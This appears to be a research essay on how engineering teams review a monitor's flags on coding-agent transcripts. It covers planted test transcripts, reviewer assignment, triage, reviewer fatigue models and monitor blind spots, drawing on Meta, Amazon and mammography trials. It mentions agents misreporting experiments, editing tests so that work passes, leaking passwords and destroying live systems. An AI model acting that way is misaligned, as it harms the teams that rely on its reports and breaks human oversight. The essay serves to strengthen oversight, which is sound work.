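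Later experiments showed that planted targets had to resemble the real ones to help people find them. When students looked for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts did little to help them find the Os. Eye tracking suggested that planted targets drew students towards similar shapes but did not make them inspect more of the display. The benefit seemed to come from making targets feel more common and not from the feedback alone.

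Other evidence is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven earlier attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to stop people missing rare targets, including pairing searchers and slowing their responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found in a laboratory that inserting known targets did not make screening more sensitive than having two people screen each image. Inserting targets may still be preferable where a second reader would cost more.

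A team could take a harmless transcript and edit it so that the agent copies a password into a public log, changes a test so that it passes, or reports an experiment it never ran. The edited transcript would go into the review queue, flagged like any other. Reviewers should know that the team plants transcripts, but not which ones. The system should reveal that a transcript was planted as soon as a reviewer records a verdict, so that nobody stops a colleague's agent over an invented problem. Planting defects in live pull requests is riskier, because someone might merge one.

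The Becker experiments suggest that planted problems should cover the kinds the team most wants to catch, including ones that are easy to miss. If every planted problem is a leaked password, engineers may get better at finding passwords but not at noticing false results. The planted problems should also be realistic. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some projected threats look unrealistic, which could make the system less effective. Reviewers who can recognise an edited transcript by its style will score well on planted problems but may still miss real ones.

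In the scattered version of the first experiment, planted targets outnumbered real ones two to one. To match that ratio, the example team would add 5.4 bad transcripts a day to its 2.7 real ones. The share of flagged transcripts with a problem would rise from 8.3% to 21%, and the team would spend an extra 54 minutes a day reading. Over 20 working days it would review 108 plants. If its engineers caught 75% of them, the team could estimate its true catch rate on that kind of plant to within about 8 percentage points. Each engineer would see only 18 plants, so if one engineer caught 75%, that person's true rate could be anywhere between about 50% and 90%. The team should therefore be cautious about ranking engineers by a single month's score.

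Unlike approval rates, planted problems can also show whether a reviewer has become careless or has learned to trust good work. Yu and colleagues propose auditing long runs of approvals, but a reviewer who correctly approves 97% of items has about a 22% chance of approving any given 50 in a row. Catching a planted problem takes attention however much the agents have improved. If reviewers catch fewer planted problems of similar difficulty after six months, they are reading less effectively. If they approve more real work but still catch as many planted problems, the extra approvals are probably justified.

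## Assigning each review to a named person

Planted problems can show how well engineers read the flags they open, but engineers may never open a flag in a shared queue. A team could instead assign each flag to a named reviewer. Meta tested this and several related schemes on ordinary code changes in 2022 and 2023, in randomised trials with thousands of engineers. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with agents' transcripts.

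### The case for a shared queue

The one real advantage of a shared queue is that any free engineer can take the next flag, so no flag has to wait for a particular person who is busy or away. Suppose six reviewers only read flags, which arrive at random, take an average of ten minutes each, and keep the reviewers busy 90% of the time. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 12 minutes if the reviewers share one queue. If software assigns the flags at random to six separate queues, the average wait is 90 minutes, because one reviewer can have ten flags waiting while another has none.

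The calculation assumes that every reviewer takes the next flag as soon as they are free. Bank cashiers do this because serving customers is their whole job. Engineers have their own projects, and as the volunteer's dilemma shows, each may reasonably hope that a colleague will take the flag. Naming a reviewer removes that hope but makes the team somewhat less flexible, and it takes an experiment to find out which effect matters more.

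### Meta's trial of naming one reviewer

At Meta, a code change's author chooses who should review it, and the change can go ahead once one reviewer accepts it. Authors may choose a whole team instead of a person, either because they don't mind who does the review or because they have changed another team's code and don't know whom to ask. Rigby and colleagues suspected that reviews assigned to a team were slow because each member expected somebody else to do them.

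In spring 2023, an experiment at Meta divided 12,500 code authors into two equal groups. When an author in one group chose only a team as reviewer, software also randomly assigned one of the three people whom Meta's recommendation system ranked highest for that change. The team apparently stayed on the change too, so a colleague could still step in. Time in review fell by 11.6% compared with the other group. This measure counts the hours a change spends waiting for reviewers or under review, but not the hours the author spends revising it.

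Reviewers did not spend measurably less time looking at each change (p = 0.37), which is some evidence that the faster reviews were not more careless. One developer worried that the new assignments would take time away from other reviews, so the researchers checked the changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant slowdown.

The trial did not measure how many defects the reviewers found, so it shows that naming a reviewer makes reviews faster, not that it makes them better. Viewing time is a weak substitute for counting defects. It would probably reveal if many reviewers were approving changes after five seconds, but not if they were looking at the screen without thinking, as the people who checked circuit boards after a robot may have done.

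The trial also changed more than one thing at once, because the software named a single person, chose somebody with relevant experience, and presumably notified them directly. Meta's other trials help a little to separate these effects. The table includes two more trials by Rigby and colleagues and one from *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022).

| What Meta changed | Size of trial | Time in review | Viewing time per change |
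|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate reviewer recommendations | 82,000 code changes | No significant change | No significant change |
| Less busy reviewers higher on the list | 28,000 authors | No significant change | No significant change |
| One named reviewer where the author chose only a team | 12,500 authors | 11.6% less | No significant change |
| Reminders after 24 hours without action | Over 30,000 engineers | 6.8% less | No significant change |

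Better reviewer recommendations alone did not speed up reviews, which suggests that assigning a named person mattered more than finding the best one. This is only weak evidence, because the improved list can't have altered many assignments. Authors picked somebody from it on about 20% of changes, compared with 17% for the old list.

Naming a reviewer could make more difference for a monitor's flags than it did for code changes. Meta requires a review of every change "without exception", so an author whose change is stuck has a good reason to chase a reviewer. Usually nobody is waiting for an engineer to read a flag, so a shared queue that only delays code reviews might mean some flags are never read.

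However, Meta's reviewers were reading colleagues' work. The best predictor of whether somebody would review a change was how much time they had recently spent looking at the author's other changes. This accounted for 34% of the recommendation system's predictive power, compared with 5% for having worked on the same files. Some people may review partly as a favour to a colleague they know, and they may feel less obliged to review an agent's work.

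### Sharing out the work

If a team always names the best-qualified person, a few people will get most of the reviews. Rigby and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects in which about 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviewing. At that ratio, roughly one engineer in the example team would read 26 flags a day, which would take more than four hours and put that engineer at risk of alert fatigue.

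Workload balancing steers reviews towards people who have done fewer of them lately. In the Meta trial with 28,000 authors, the system ranked potential reviewers by

adjusted score = original score / e^(0.1W)

where W is the time a person spent reviewing over the previous seven days. If two people start with the same score but one has a W that is higher by 5, that person's adjusted score is 39% lower. The system applied the formula only to its top five candidates, and the author then chose among them.

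When Rigby and colleagues tried this on records of past reviews, the person at the top of the new list had 73% less recent review work than the person at the top of the old one. When real authors used the new list, the reduction was only 18%. Authors accepted a less busy reviewer who knew the code reasonably well, but otherwise looked further down the list for someone more experienced. They chose the first name on 20% of changes instead of 30%.

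Microsoft had earlier reported better results with a system that suggested reviewers and balanced their workloads in five of its repositories, described in *WhoDo* (Asthana, Kumar and colleagues, 2019). According to Rigby and colleagues, the system cut review times by 14% to 21%, depending on the project. Meta's trial, which found no change in review times, was not an exact repeat. Some of Microsoft's reviewers had complained about recommendations for projects they didn't work on. To avoid this, Meta gave workload little weight, reordered only five names and left the choice to the code's author. These precautions helped keep reviews with people who knew the code, but also made it easier to keep sending work to the usual people. Ericsson tried a similar system but decided not to adopt it after examining 47 changes by hand and finding no reduction in review time or workload.

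No code author chooses who reads a monitor's flag, so a team could enforce an even workload. A flag about the payment system might then go to the only engineer with free time, even if that engineer has never seen the payment code. Code authors at Meta evidently thought it was often a mistake to put an even workload ahead of experience, although nobody measured whether the experienced reviewers they preferred found more defects.

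### Reminders and escalation

A named reviewer can still forget to review a change. Meta's NudgeBot found code changes that had gone 24 hours without action, predicted which of the assigned reviewers were most likely to respond, and sent them a chat message with buttons for acting on the change. In a trial, the average time to a reviewer's first action fell by 9.9% and total time in review fell by 6.8%. Meta also reports a 12% fall in the share of changes that waited more than three days.

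The evidence for reminders is weaker than the evidence for naming a reviewer, and again nobody counted defects. The 6.8% reduction only just met the usual 5% standard for statistical significance (p = 0.049) and would have failed the 1% standard that Rigby and colleagues used.

Reminders should help with both forgetfulness and diffusion of responsibility, because a message to one or two people singles them out from the group. But a bot that reminds whoever is most likely to respond gives more work to the most conscientious people. Reminders are also alerts, and the New York clinicians accepted a smaller share of alerts when they got more of them per visit. A 24-hour wait would be too long for some flags, such as one about a leaked password.

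Meta also built a feature, inspired by autoplay on video services, that offers engineers another change to review as soon as they finish one. It increased daily review actions by 17%. This could help a team clear a backlog of flags, but it could also encourage engineers to read many similar items without a break, which is when habituation seems most likely.

Escalation passes an unanswered item to someone else after a deadline, as some hospitals do with a backup nurse. If the example team's named reviewer handles 80% of flags within two hours and a backup handles 80% of the rest, together they handle 96%. The backup would receive about 6.5 flags a day, compared with 32.4 if the team sent every flag to both of them from the start.

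The named reviewer may relax because there is a backup. If they deal with only half of the flags in time, the backup receives 16.2 a day and the pair together handles 90% of all flags. The total handled falls fairly little, but many more flags wait two hours and the backup has much more work. The team could at least see this from the number of flags passing their deadline, whereas in a shared queue nobody can tell whose neglect caused a delay.

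The deadline clock should run until the reviewer records a decision. If opening a flag stops the clock, a busy reviewer can open the flag, close it and forget about it. Meta's trials did not test escalation, so these points rest on reasoning and on the experience of hospitals, where the evidence is also limited.

### Rotating the job

A team can also appoint a duty reviewer, who reads all the flags for a day or a week and then hands over to a colleague. Everybody knows whose job it is, and the other engineers can work without interruption. In the example team, each engineer would spend 5.4 hours reading flags on one working day in six.

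| Arrangement | Flags each reviewer reads in 20 working days | Real problems among them |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent reviewer | 648 | 54 |
| Rotation among three engineers | 216 | 18 |
| Rotation among all six | 108 | 9 |

Rotation may limit habituation, since each engineer sees far fewer flags than a permanent reviewer would. But each engineer would see the same number if the team split the flags evenly every day. Any tendency to miss rare problems would also remain under rotation, because about one flag in twelve is real whoever reads it.

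The table also shows a drawback of rotation. A permanent reviewer would see 54 real problems in a month and could learn to recognise them much faster than someone who sees nine. Rotation can also hide patterns that develop slowly. If an agent reads one unnecessary directory every night, a permanent reviewer may become suspicious by the third night, while three different duty reviewers might each dismiss a small oddity. A written handover would help if people wrote it carefully.

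Evidence on rotation itself is scarce. The closest is Meta's trial, which compared choosing at random among three experienced people with naming nobody. It didn't test always naming the same expert, so it can't show whether rotation is better than a permanent reviewer. The GitHub data on habituation can't show this either, because they don't cover whether reviewers become stricter again after a break.

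Meta's method is still a sensible compromise, because it varies the reviewer while choosing only from people who are likely to understand the change. It may also be fairer. Rigby and colleagues cite research at Google that found authors chose men as reviewers more often than women, and that random selection evened this out.

### Making the developer responsible

A team could avoid most of these decisions by making whoever started an agent responsible for its flags. This person knows what the agent was supposed to do and can usually stop it. Because the team already knows who started each agent, every flag has an owner as soon as it arrives. The team also has less need to divide up the work, since developers who start more agents get more flags.

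The drawback, as with reviewing the agent's code, is that developers would be judging work they wanted done. Suppose a monitor flags an agent for changing a test so that its code passes. A developer who has promised the feature by the end of the day has a reason to decide, perhaps sincerely, that the old test was wrong.

It therefore seems better to split the job between two people for serious flags. The developer who started the agent would stop it if necessary, explain what it was doing and repair any damage, but a second named engineer would decide whether to close the flag. This takes up a colleague's time, so a team probably can't do it for every minor flag, such as a deleted temporary file.

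Some runs also have no obvious developer to ask, for example when a nightly schedule or another agent started the run, or when the person who set up the agent has left the company. For these cases the team needs an owner for the agent as well as for each run. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recommends putting one person, "not a committee", on record as answerable for how each AI system performs.

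This is an opinion article and doesn't compare systems with one owner to systems with a committee. It cites a study in which people showed less automation bias when researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Similarly, Cymek found that pairs stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback. In both cases, people expected somebody to judge how well they did the task. An owner may not feel that pressure if nobody consults the register that lists their name.

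### Senior approval at Amazon

A company can also require approval from somebody senior. This would help most if junior reviewers miss problems because they lack experience, and less if nobody has time to read the work.

In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's retail site, the Financial Times reported that the company would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers both that story and Amazon's statement that no such requirement exists. Amazon itself has called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false", so the rule remains unconfirmed.

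Amazon does seem to have tightened its reviews in some way. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says CNBC obtained an internal note in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day rule requiring engineers to get two reviews before changing any of 335 critical systems. These reports don't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, since a rule about critical systems can apply to every change, whether or not anybody used AI.

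Amazon says only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that outage, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer might well have known the wiki was wrong. But if the rule had covered only AI-assisted changes, it would not have applied unless the engineer had mentioned where the advice came from.

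Such a rule could also overwhelm the senior staff. Suppose two of the example team's engineers are senior, and the other four start 200 of the 300 daily runs. If each of those 200 runs needs ten minutes of a senior engineer's time, the two have 33 hours of reviewing to do each day and only 16 working hours between them. They would have to delay most of the work or approve it unread. If only a tenth of those runs needed senior approval, each senior engineer would spend an hour and 40 minutes a day on reviews, which is feasible. Meta has tested a similar selective approach, in which Girish Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues (2026) tried to get more qualified people to review high-risk changes.

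### Blame without control

Any of these schemes can assign someone a job they can't do. Suppose Maria is the named reviewer for 60 flags, has one hour to read them, and gets through six. One of the other 54 is about a deleted customer database, and the records show that Maria was responsible for it. The team now knows whom to blame, but assigning the flag to her made it no more likely to be read properly.

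The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of position, in which a person absorbs the blame for an automated system they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, though here the person protects the technology and its makers.

RAND discusses a possible example, a fatal accident in 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car's automated system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake. The case ended five years later, when the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had some control, because they could have braked. But it is hard to stay ready to brake when the system almost always brakes for itself, for much the same reasons that it is hard to read the fiftieth harmless transcript.

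Coding agents have already prompted similar arguments. In December 2025, according to the blog Last Week in AWS, Amazon's coding agent Kiro tore down and replaced part of a live system, and a tool for tracking cloud costs stopped working in mainland China. Amazon blamed "user error" in the form of badly configured access controls. That may be fair, since people decide how much access an agent has, and better settings could have prevented the damage. How much blame the user deserves depends on whether they were responsible for those settings and could have foreseen what the agent would do with that access.

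A team can check whether it is being fair to a named reviewer before anything goes wrong. Multiplying the number of flags Maria received by ten minutes would have shown that she needed ten hours. A reviewer also needs to be able to stop the agent and decline flags she doesn't understand. Reviewers at Meta can resign from a change they don't feel qualified to review. When a reviewer declines a flag, the system should pass it to another named person so that it doesn't return to the shared queue.

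Naming people may also make a shortage of reviewers easier to notice. A reviewer with sixty unread flags under their own name has a strong reason to ask for help, whereas no one in particular is responsible for those flags in a shared queue. Whether this helps depends on whether the manager finds another reviewer or tells the current one to read faster.

### What European law requires

Article 26(2) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. An organisation that gives a reviewer one hour to do ten hours of reading, or no power to stop the system, would probably not meet this requirement.

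Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control. The requirement to verify separately is important because the nurses in Westbrook's study rarely made their double-checks independently.

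Neither rule applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU published an amending law that delays them. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Most coding agents will fall outside these rules even then. The Act's high-risk uses include analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025), but not writing software. Teams that supervise ordinary coding agents therefore don't have to follow Article 26(2), though they can use it as a model. The list does include AI that allocates tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour, so software that picks reviewers from their past activity might count as high-risk even when the agents they review do not.

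## Choosing what people read

Maria had sixty flags assigned to her and time to read six. The team had decided who would read the flags but not which six she should read. Time an engineer spends on one transcript is unavailable for another, so a team can treat triage as a way to find the most serious problems in its limited reading time.

### Twelve transcripts a day

Suppose the engineers in the example team can spare two hours a day between them, which is enough to read 12 transcripts. Their monitor raises about 32 flags a day, and 2.7 of these point to real, serious problems. If the engineers read flags in order of arrival, they open 37% of them, including about one of the real ones.

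Now suppose the team switches to a stricter monitor, which flags 80% of the problem transcripts and 3% of the others.

| Per day | Original monitor | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Problem transcripts flagged | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmless transcripts flagged | 29.7 | 8.9 |
| Total flags | 32.4 | 11.3 |
| Flags read in two hours | 12 | 11.3 |
| Problem transcripts read | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The stricter monitor misses 0.6 problems a day instead of 0.3, but people read more than twice as many of the actual problems. Because problems are rare, nearly all the flags it drops are false.

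This advantage holds only when reading time is short. With the original monitor, one in 12 flags is a real problem, so the engineers would need to open about 29 flags a day, which takes nearly five hours, to find 2.4 real problems. If they had more time than that, they would find more with the original monitor. The right threshold therefore depends on how much the team can read, which a vendor who sets the threshold in advance won't know.

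The number of flags also varies from day to day. Even with the stricter monitor, more than 12 flags would arrive on about one day in three, and the team would have to leave some for later.

Ranking the original monitor's 32 flags by risk score and reading the top 12 gives a similar gain. If the stricter monitor is the original with a higher threshold, its 11 flags are the top 11 on that list. Ranking works better when the number of flags varies from day to day, because the engineers can read further down the list when fewer flags arrive.

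Both methods depend on the monitor's scores. If the scores were unrelated to real risk, the top 12 flags would contain one problem on average, the same as the first 12 to arrive. Ranking can also hide the same kind of problem every day. If the monitor gives low scores to agents that misreport experiments, nobody will read those flags, whereas engineers who read in order of arrival would open about a third of them.

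The ranking should take into account both how likely a problem is and how long it would take to repair. A flag with a 10% chance of a problem that would take 100 hours to repair has an average loss of 10 hours. A flag with a 60% chance of a five-hour problem has an average loss of three hours, so it should rank second even though it is far more likely to be real.

### A reviewer who tires

These calculations assume that engineers read the twelfth transcript as well as the first. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and models a person who approves or rejects an agent's actions. The reviewer's chance of stopping a dangerous action is

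r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 max(0, l − C))

where l is the number of actions reviewed so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer stops every dangerous action up to number C. After that, the chance falls by two percentage points with each action until it reaches 20%. If C is 25, for example, it is 50% at the fiftieth action and 20% from the sixty-fifth onwards.

Turan compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, mostly difficult cases such as installing a package or running a disguised delete command. Turan labeled 83 of them as actions that should be blocked or need a person's approval. A guard (software that decides which actions need a person's review) gave each action a risk score, using fixed rules for the clear cases and an AI model for the rest. It allowed actions that scored below a threshold and sent the others to the simulated reviewer. Turan varied the threshold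 to see how many dangerous actions got past both the guard and the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity C | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything to the reviewer does worse because harmless actions take attention away from dangerous ones. With C at 25, a reviewer who sees all 125 actions has an average reliability of 48%. If the guard sends only the 80 it rates riskiest, the average rises to 65%. The guard lets through some dangerous actions among the other 45, but the reviewer stops enough additional ones among the 80 to outweigh that loss. If the guard sends too few, the dangerous actions it lets through outweigh the gain.

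This penalty depends on the order in which the reviewer sees the actions. In the model, harmless actions are mixed in with the dangerous ones, so the reviewer is more tired by the time they reach the dangerous ones. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end could do no harm, because even a tired reviewer stops 20% of the dangerous actions, while every dangerous action the guard allows goes ahead. An agent paused at an approval prompt can't easily wait for a ranking, but a team can rank the flags on finished transcripts. The model therefore supports asking for fewer approvals more strongly than it supports raising fewer flags.

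Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it, and acknowledges that the result therefore follows from the formula and is not a finding about people. One person labelled the 125 actions in the data. Turan tested agreement between raters using AI personas, which agreed only moderately. A "pragmatic" persona rated 87 of the actions safe, while a "cautious" one rated 45 safe.

Real reviewers may tire much more slowly than the model assumes. The mammogram specialists in the British trial read up to 200 cases without a long break and showed no clear loss of accuracy. Fatigue of this kind would also hardly affect the example team's budget, because even if one engineer with a capacity of 10 read all 12 transcripts, their reliability on the last one would still be 96%. The model matters more for someone who faces a hundred approval prompts in an afternoon.

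### Learning when to defer

Turan took the main ideas from research on when software should make a decision itself and when it should pass the case to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces the simplest approach to work by Chow in 1970, in which the software passes a case to a person when it has low confidence in its own answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues objected that this ignores how well the person would do. They proposed "learning to defer", in which the software also learns where people make mistakes and passes on a case when the person is more likely to be right. Passing on a case that is equally hard for both takes up the person's time without improving the answer.

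*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) treats the choice as a budgeting problem. The software handles some cases alone and people divide a fixed amount of effort among the others, with the aim of minimizing total errors. The researchers tested this on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs and an algorithm on about 4%. When the algorithm handled only the photographs that suited it and doctors concentrated on the rest, the error rate fell to about 3.5%.

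The improvement had two causes. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs but did badly on a small group, which the doctors could take over. Leaving the easy photographs to the algorithm also freed enough of the doctors' time for several of them to look at each hard one.

Reading a flag is most useful when it could change what the team does, so the flags with the highest risk scores are not always the best ones to read. If a monitor gives a near-100% probability that an agent is deleting a live database, somebody should stop the agent at once, and spending ten minutes reading first would only delay that.

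Early versions of learning to defer put no limit on how much work a person could receive, so if one expert was better than everyone else, the best policy was to send that expert every case. Alves and colleagues instead estimate how likely each person is to get each case wrong, then look for the assignments that minimize the total expected loss from errors while keeping everyone within their workload limit.

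Suppose Maria spots 90% of problems in payment code and 70% of other problems, while Tom spots 50% of problems in payment code and 65% of others. Two transcripts contain one problem each, one in payment code and one elsewhere, and each engineer has time to read one transcript. If Maria reads the payment transcript and Tom reads the other, they find an average of 1.55 problems, compared with 1.2 if they swap. Tom should therefore read the other transcript, even though Maria is better at spotting both kinds of problem.

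In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, this method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for how people warm up over the first few cases and later tire, so the choice of which cases to send someone depends on how much attention they have left. Its method beat earlier ones on four sets of images, but the people were again simulated.

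Capacity also depends on how much work is already waiting. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. They criticise the usual practice of sending a post to a person whenever its score falls between two fixed thresholds. Their algorithm compares the expected harm of relying on the AI's decision with the delay that one more review would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. As the backlog grows, the expected harm must be higher for a post to get a review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes the costs of reviewing and waiting in a similar problem.

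The example team could do something similar without the mathematics. On a quiet day, it might read a flag that has a 5% chance of being real, but leave the same flag unread when a broken test has filled the queue.

The more elaborate methods require estimates of how often each engineer misses each kind of problem. The example team has only 2.7 real flags a day to base these estimates on, and it never finds out about many of the misses. Planted test cases would help, but the team would need many of them to detect a difference between two engineers' miss rates. A small team can probably justify only a simple ranking, adjusted for who knows the code.

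### Extra review for Meta's riskiest changes

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a language model that Meta trained to estimate how likely a code change is to cause a serious production incident. In a five-week randomised trial, Meta gave extra attention to about half of the riskiest 5% of changes (7,813 of 15,794). The others went through ordinary review.

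For each change in the first group, software named an additional reviewer. It warned authors who tried to merge a change that was still high-risk without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. Authors could bypass the warning by giving a reason, such as an urgent fix, or clear the risk signal by adding a plan for undoing the change safely.

| Outcome | Relative change compared with ordinary review |
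|---|---|
| Reviewers' comments | 6.2% more |
| Comments of at least 200 characters | 9% more |
| Versions of each change | 4.9% more |
| Changes with a final risk score below the high-risk threshold | 9.6% more |
| Changes abandoned | 13.1% more |
| Time reviewers spent looking at the change | 1.0% more |
| Time from first publication to merging | 0.5% more |

These are relative differences. If 20% of changes would have ended below the threshold under ordinary review, about 22% would have with the extra attention.

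The results are encouraging because the company got more discussion and more revision with almost no delay. However, as Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge, a risk score is a model's prediction, not a count of incidents. Authors also had a reason to lower the score, since changes below the threshold didn't need the extra approval. Some probably made their code safer, while others may have found edits that lowered the score without removing the fault. The rise in abandoned changes is also hard to interpret, because an author might abandon a dangerous change or a useful one that had become too much trouble.

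If a second person had read each change as closely as the first, total viewing time should have risen by much more than 1%. The named reviewer may often have been someone who would have reviewed the change anyway, or may have looked at it only briefly. Like Meta's trial on team-assigned reviews, this one did not count the defects reviewers found.

Engineers complained that the system often chose the wrong person, so Meta tested a new method of choosing the extra reviewer on 5,372 changes. The new method gave more weight to recent, substantial work on the same code. The people it chose made 9.9% more comments, and total viewing time rose by 10.8%. The share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not change significantly. Either the closer reading did not make the code safer or the risk score did not capture the improvement, and only a count of later incidents could show which.

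### Mammograms read once or twice

MASAI, a large trial in Swedish breast cancer screening, did measure what happened later. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the AI gave each woman's mammograms a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

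| | AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Triage alone can't explain this result, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with a score of 8 or more. Radiologists were told to finish their own reading before turning on the marks, but they could see the risk score from the start. The researchers intended the score to make them quicker to suspect cancer in high-risk cases and slower in low-risk ones, in effect trying to use people's sensitivity to how common a target is. Some radiologists may also have taken more care when they knew nobody else would read the same mammogram.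 The trial can't separate these effects.

Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more doesn't prove that fewer dangerous ones were missed. The trial therefore tracked how many women were later diagnosed with a cancer that screening had not found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 of these "interval cancers" per 1,000 women with AI support (about 82 women) and 1.76 with standard screening (about 93). The difference could easily be chance, as the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

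AI-supported screening found 80.5% of all the cancers known by the end of the follow-up, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage slightly. Randomly assigned groups of the same size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. Some of the extra 65 may be slow-growing cancers, and the standard group may have had similar ones that screening missed and that had not yet come to light. The interval cancers are a fairer test, and they show that the radiologists cut their reading by nearly half without missing many more dangerous cancers, and possibly while missing fewer.

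In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez also credits the trial for going beyond detection and recall figures. This is the main reason the trial is stronger evidence than anything yet available for agents. A woman whose cancer the radiologists missed will usually find out, and her doctors will record it. When an engineer misses a problem in a transcript, it may never be discovered. An attacker might not use a leaked password for a year, and nobody may ever repeat an experiment that an agent misreported. Unless a company later counts what people missed, it can measure how much reading triage saves but not how many problems go unnoticed as a result.

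In the trial, at least one person still read every woman's mammograms. The trial therefore supports saving second readings for high-risk cases, but it doesn't show that people can safely skip the low-risk ones, as the example team does with the nearly 90% of transcripts its monitor doesn't flag. Each mammogram takes so little time that specialists can read them all once, but the team's engineers can't read every transcript.

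### Sending unready work back

A team can also save reading time by refusing to review work that isn't ready. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they handle agent-written pull requests. Before starting a review, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description of the change or its purpose, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same conditions whoever wrote the code.

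The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic description, which 64.9% of respondents selected. About half would put off reviewing a very large change that had not been split up, or one that altered the software's behaviour without adding tests.

If a reviewer postpones a pull request without telling anyone, it stays in the queue without a clear owner. A rule that sends it back to the developer who started the agent makes clear who should act next, and that developer can often add the missing explanation faster than a reviewer could work it out.

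Of the 171 usable suggestions respondents made for team guidelines, a third were requests for evidence suited to the type of change, such as instructions for reversing a database update. Another 17.5% were for controls on volume, including a limit on how many agent-written pull requests could be open at once. Such a limit makes developers do some of the triage themselves, because they have to decide which of their agents' changes most deserve a colleague's time.

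An agent can meet many of these conditions without improving the code. It can easily write a confident description, and its tests can pass because they check very little. One respondent complained that AI "hallucinates mock data, tests tautologies, or misses critical edge cases". Reviewers seem to know this. Even with all automated tests passing, 52.3% said they would probably accept a person's reorganisation of existing code without further explanation, but only 19.7% said the same of an agent's. The questions about agents always came second and were worded slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller.

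Rules that require something from a person are harder to satisfy automatically. A team could ask the developer to explain what they checked and be ready to answer questions. The developer might still ask an agent to write the explanation, but would risk being unable to answer a colleague's questions about it.

The survey records what people say they do or want, and it did not test whether entry rules shorten queues or catch more defects. The researchers collected almost 3,900 developers' email addresses and also advertised on LinkedIn, so the people who replied are a small, self-selected group who may feel more strongly about the subject than most.

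Entry rules also cover only finished code. Returning a pull request does not undo anything the agent did while writing it, so the monitor should still scan the transcript. The team should limit resubmissions too, because an agent that can easily resubmit may keep changing the description until the pull request passes.

### Reading what the monitor didn't flag

All of these schemes direct people towards work that already looks risky or away from work that looks unready. None would reveal a kind of problem that the monitor doesn't recognise. Planted test cases can expose some of the problems the monitor misses, but only those that somebody thought to plant. People have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts to find the others.

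Lykouris and Weng describe a related difficulty in content moderation, which they call selective sampling. People review only the posts the software sends them, and the software learns from those reviews. If the example team improved its monitor using only the engineers' verdicts on flags, the monitor could learn to raise fewer false alarms but would learn nothing about problems it had never flagged. Lykouris and Weng address this by sometimes sending a post to a reviewer mainly because the verdict would improve later decisions.

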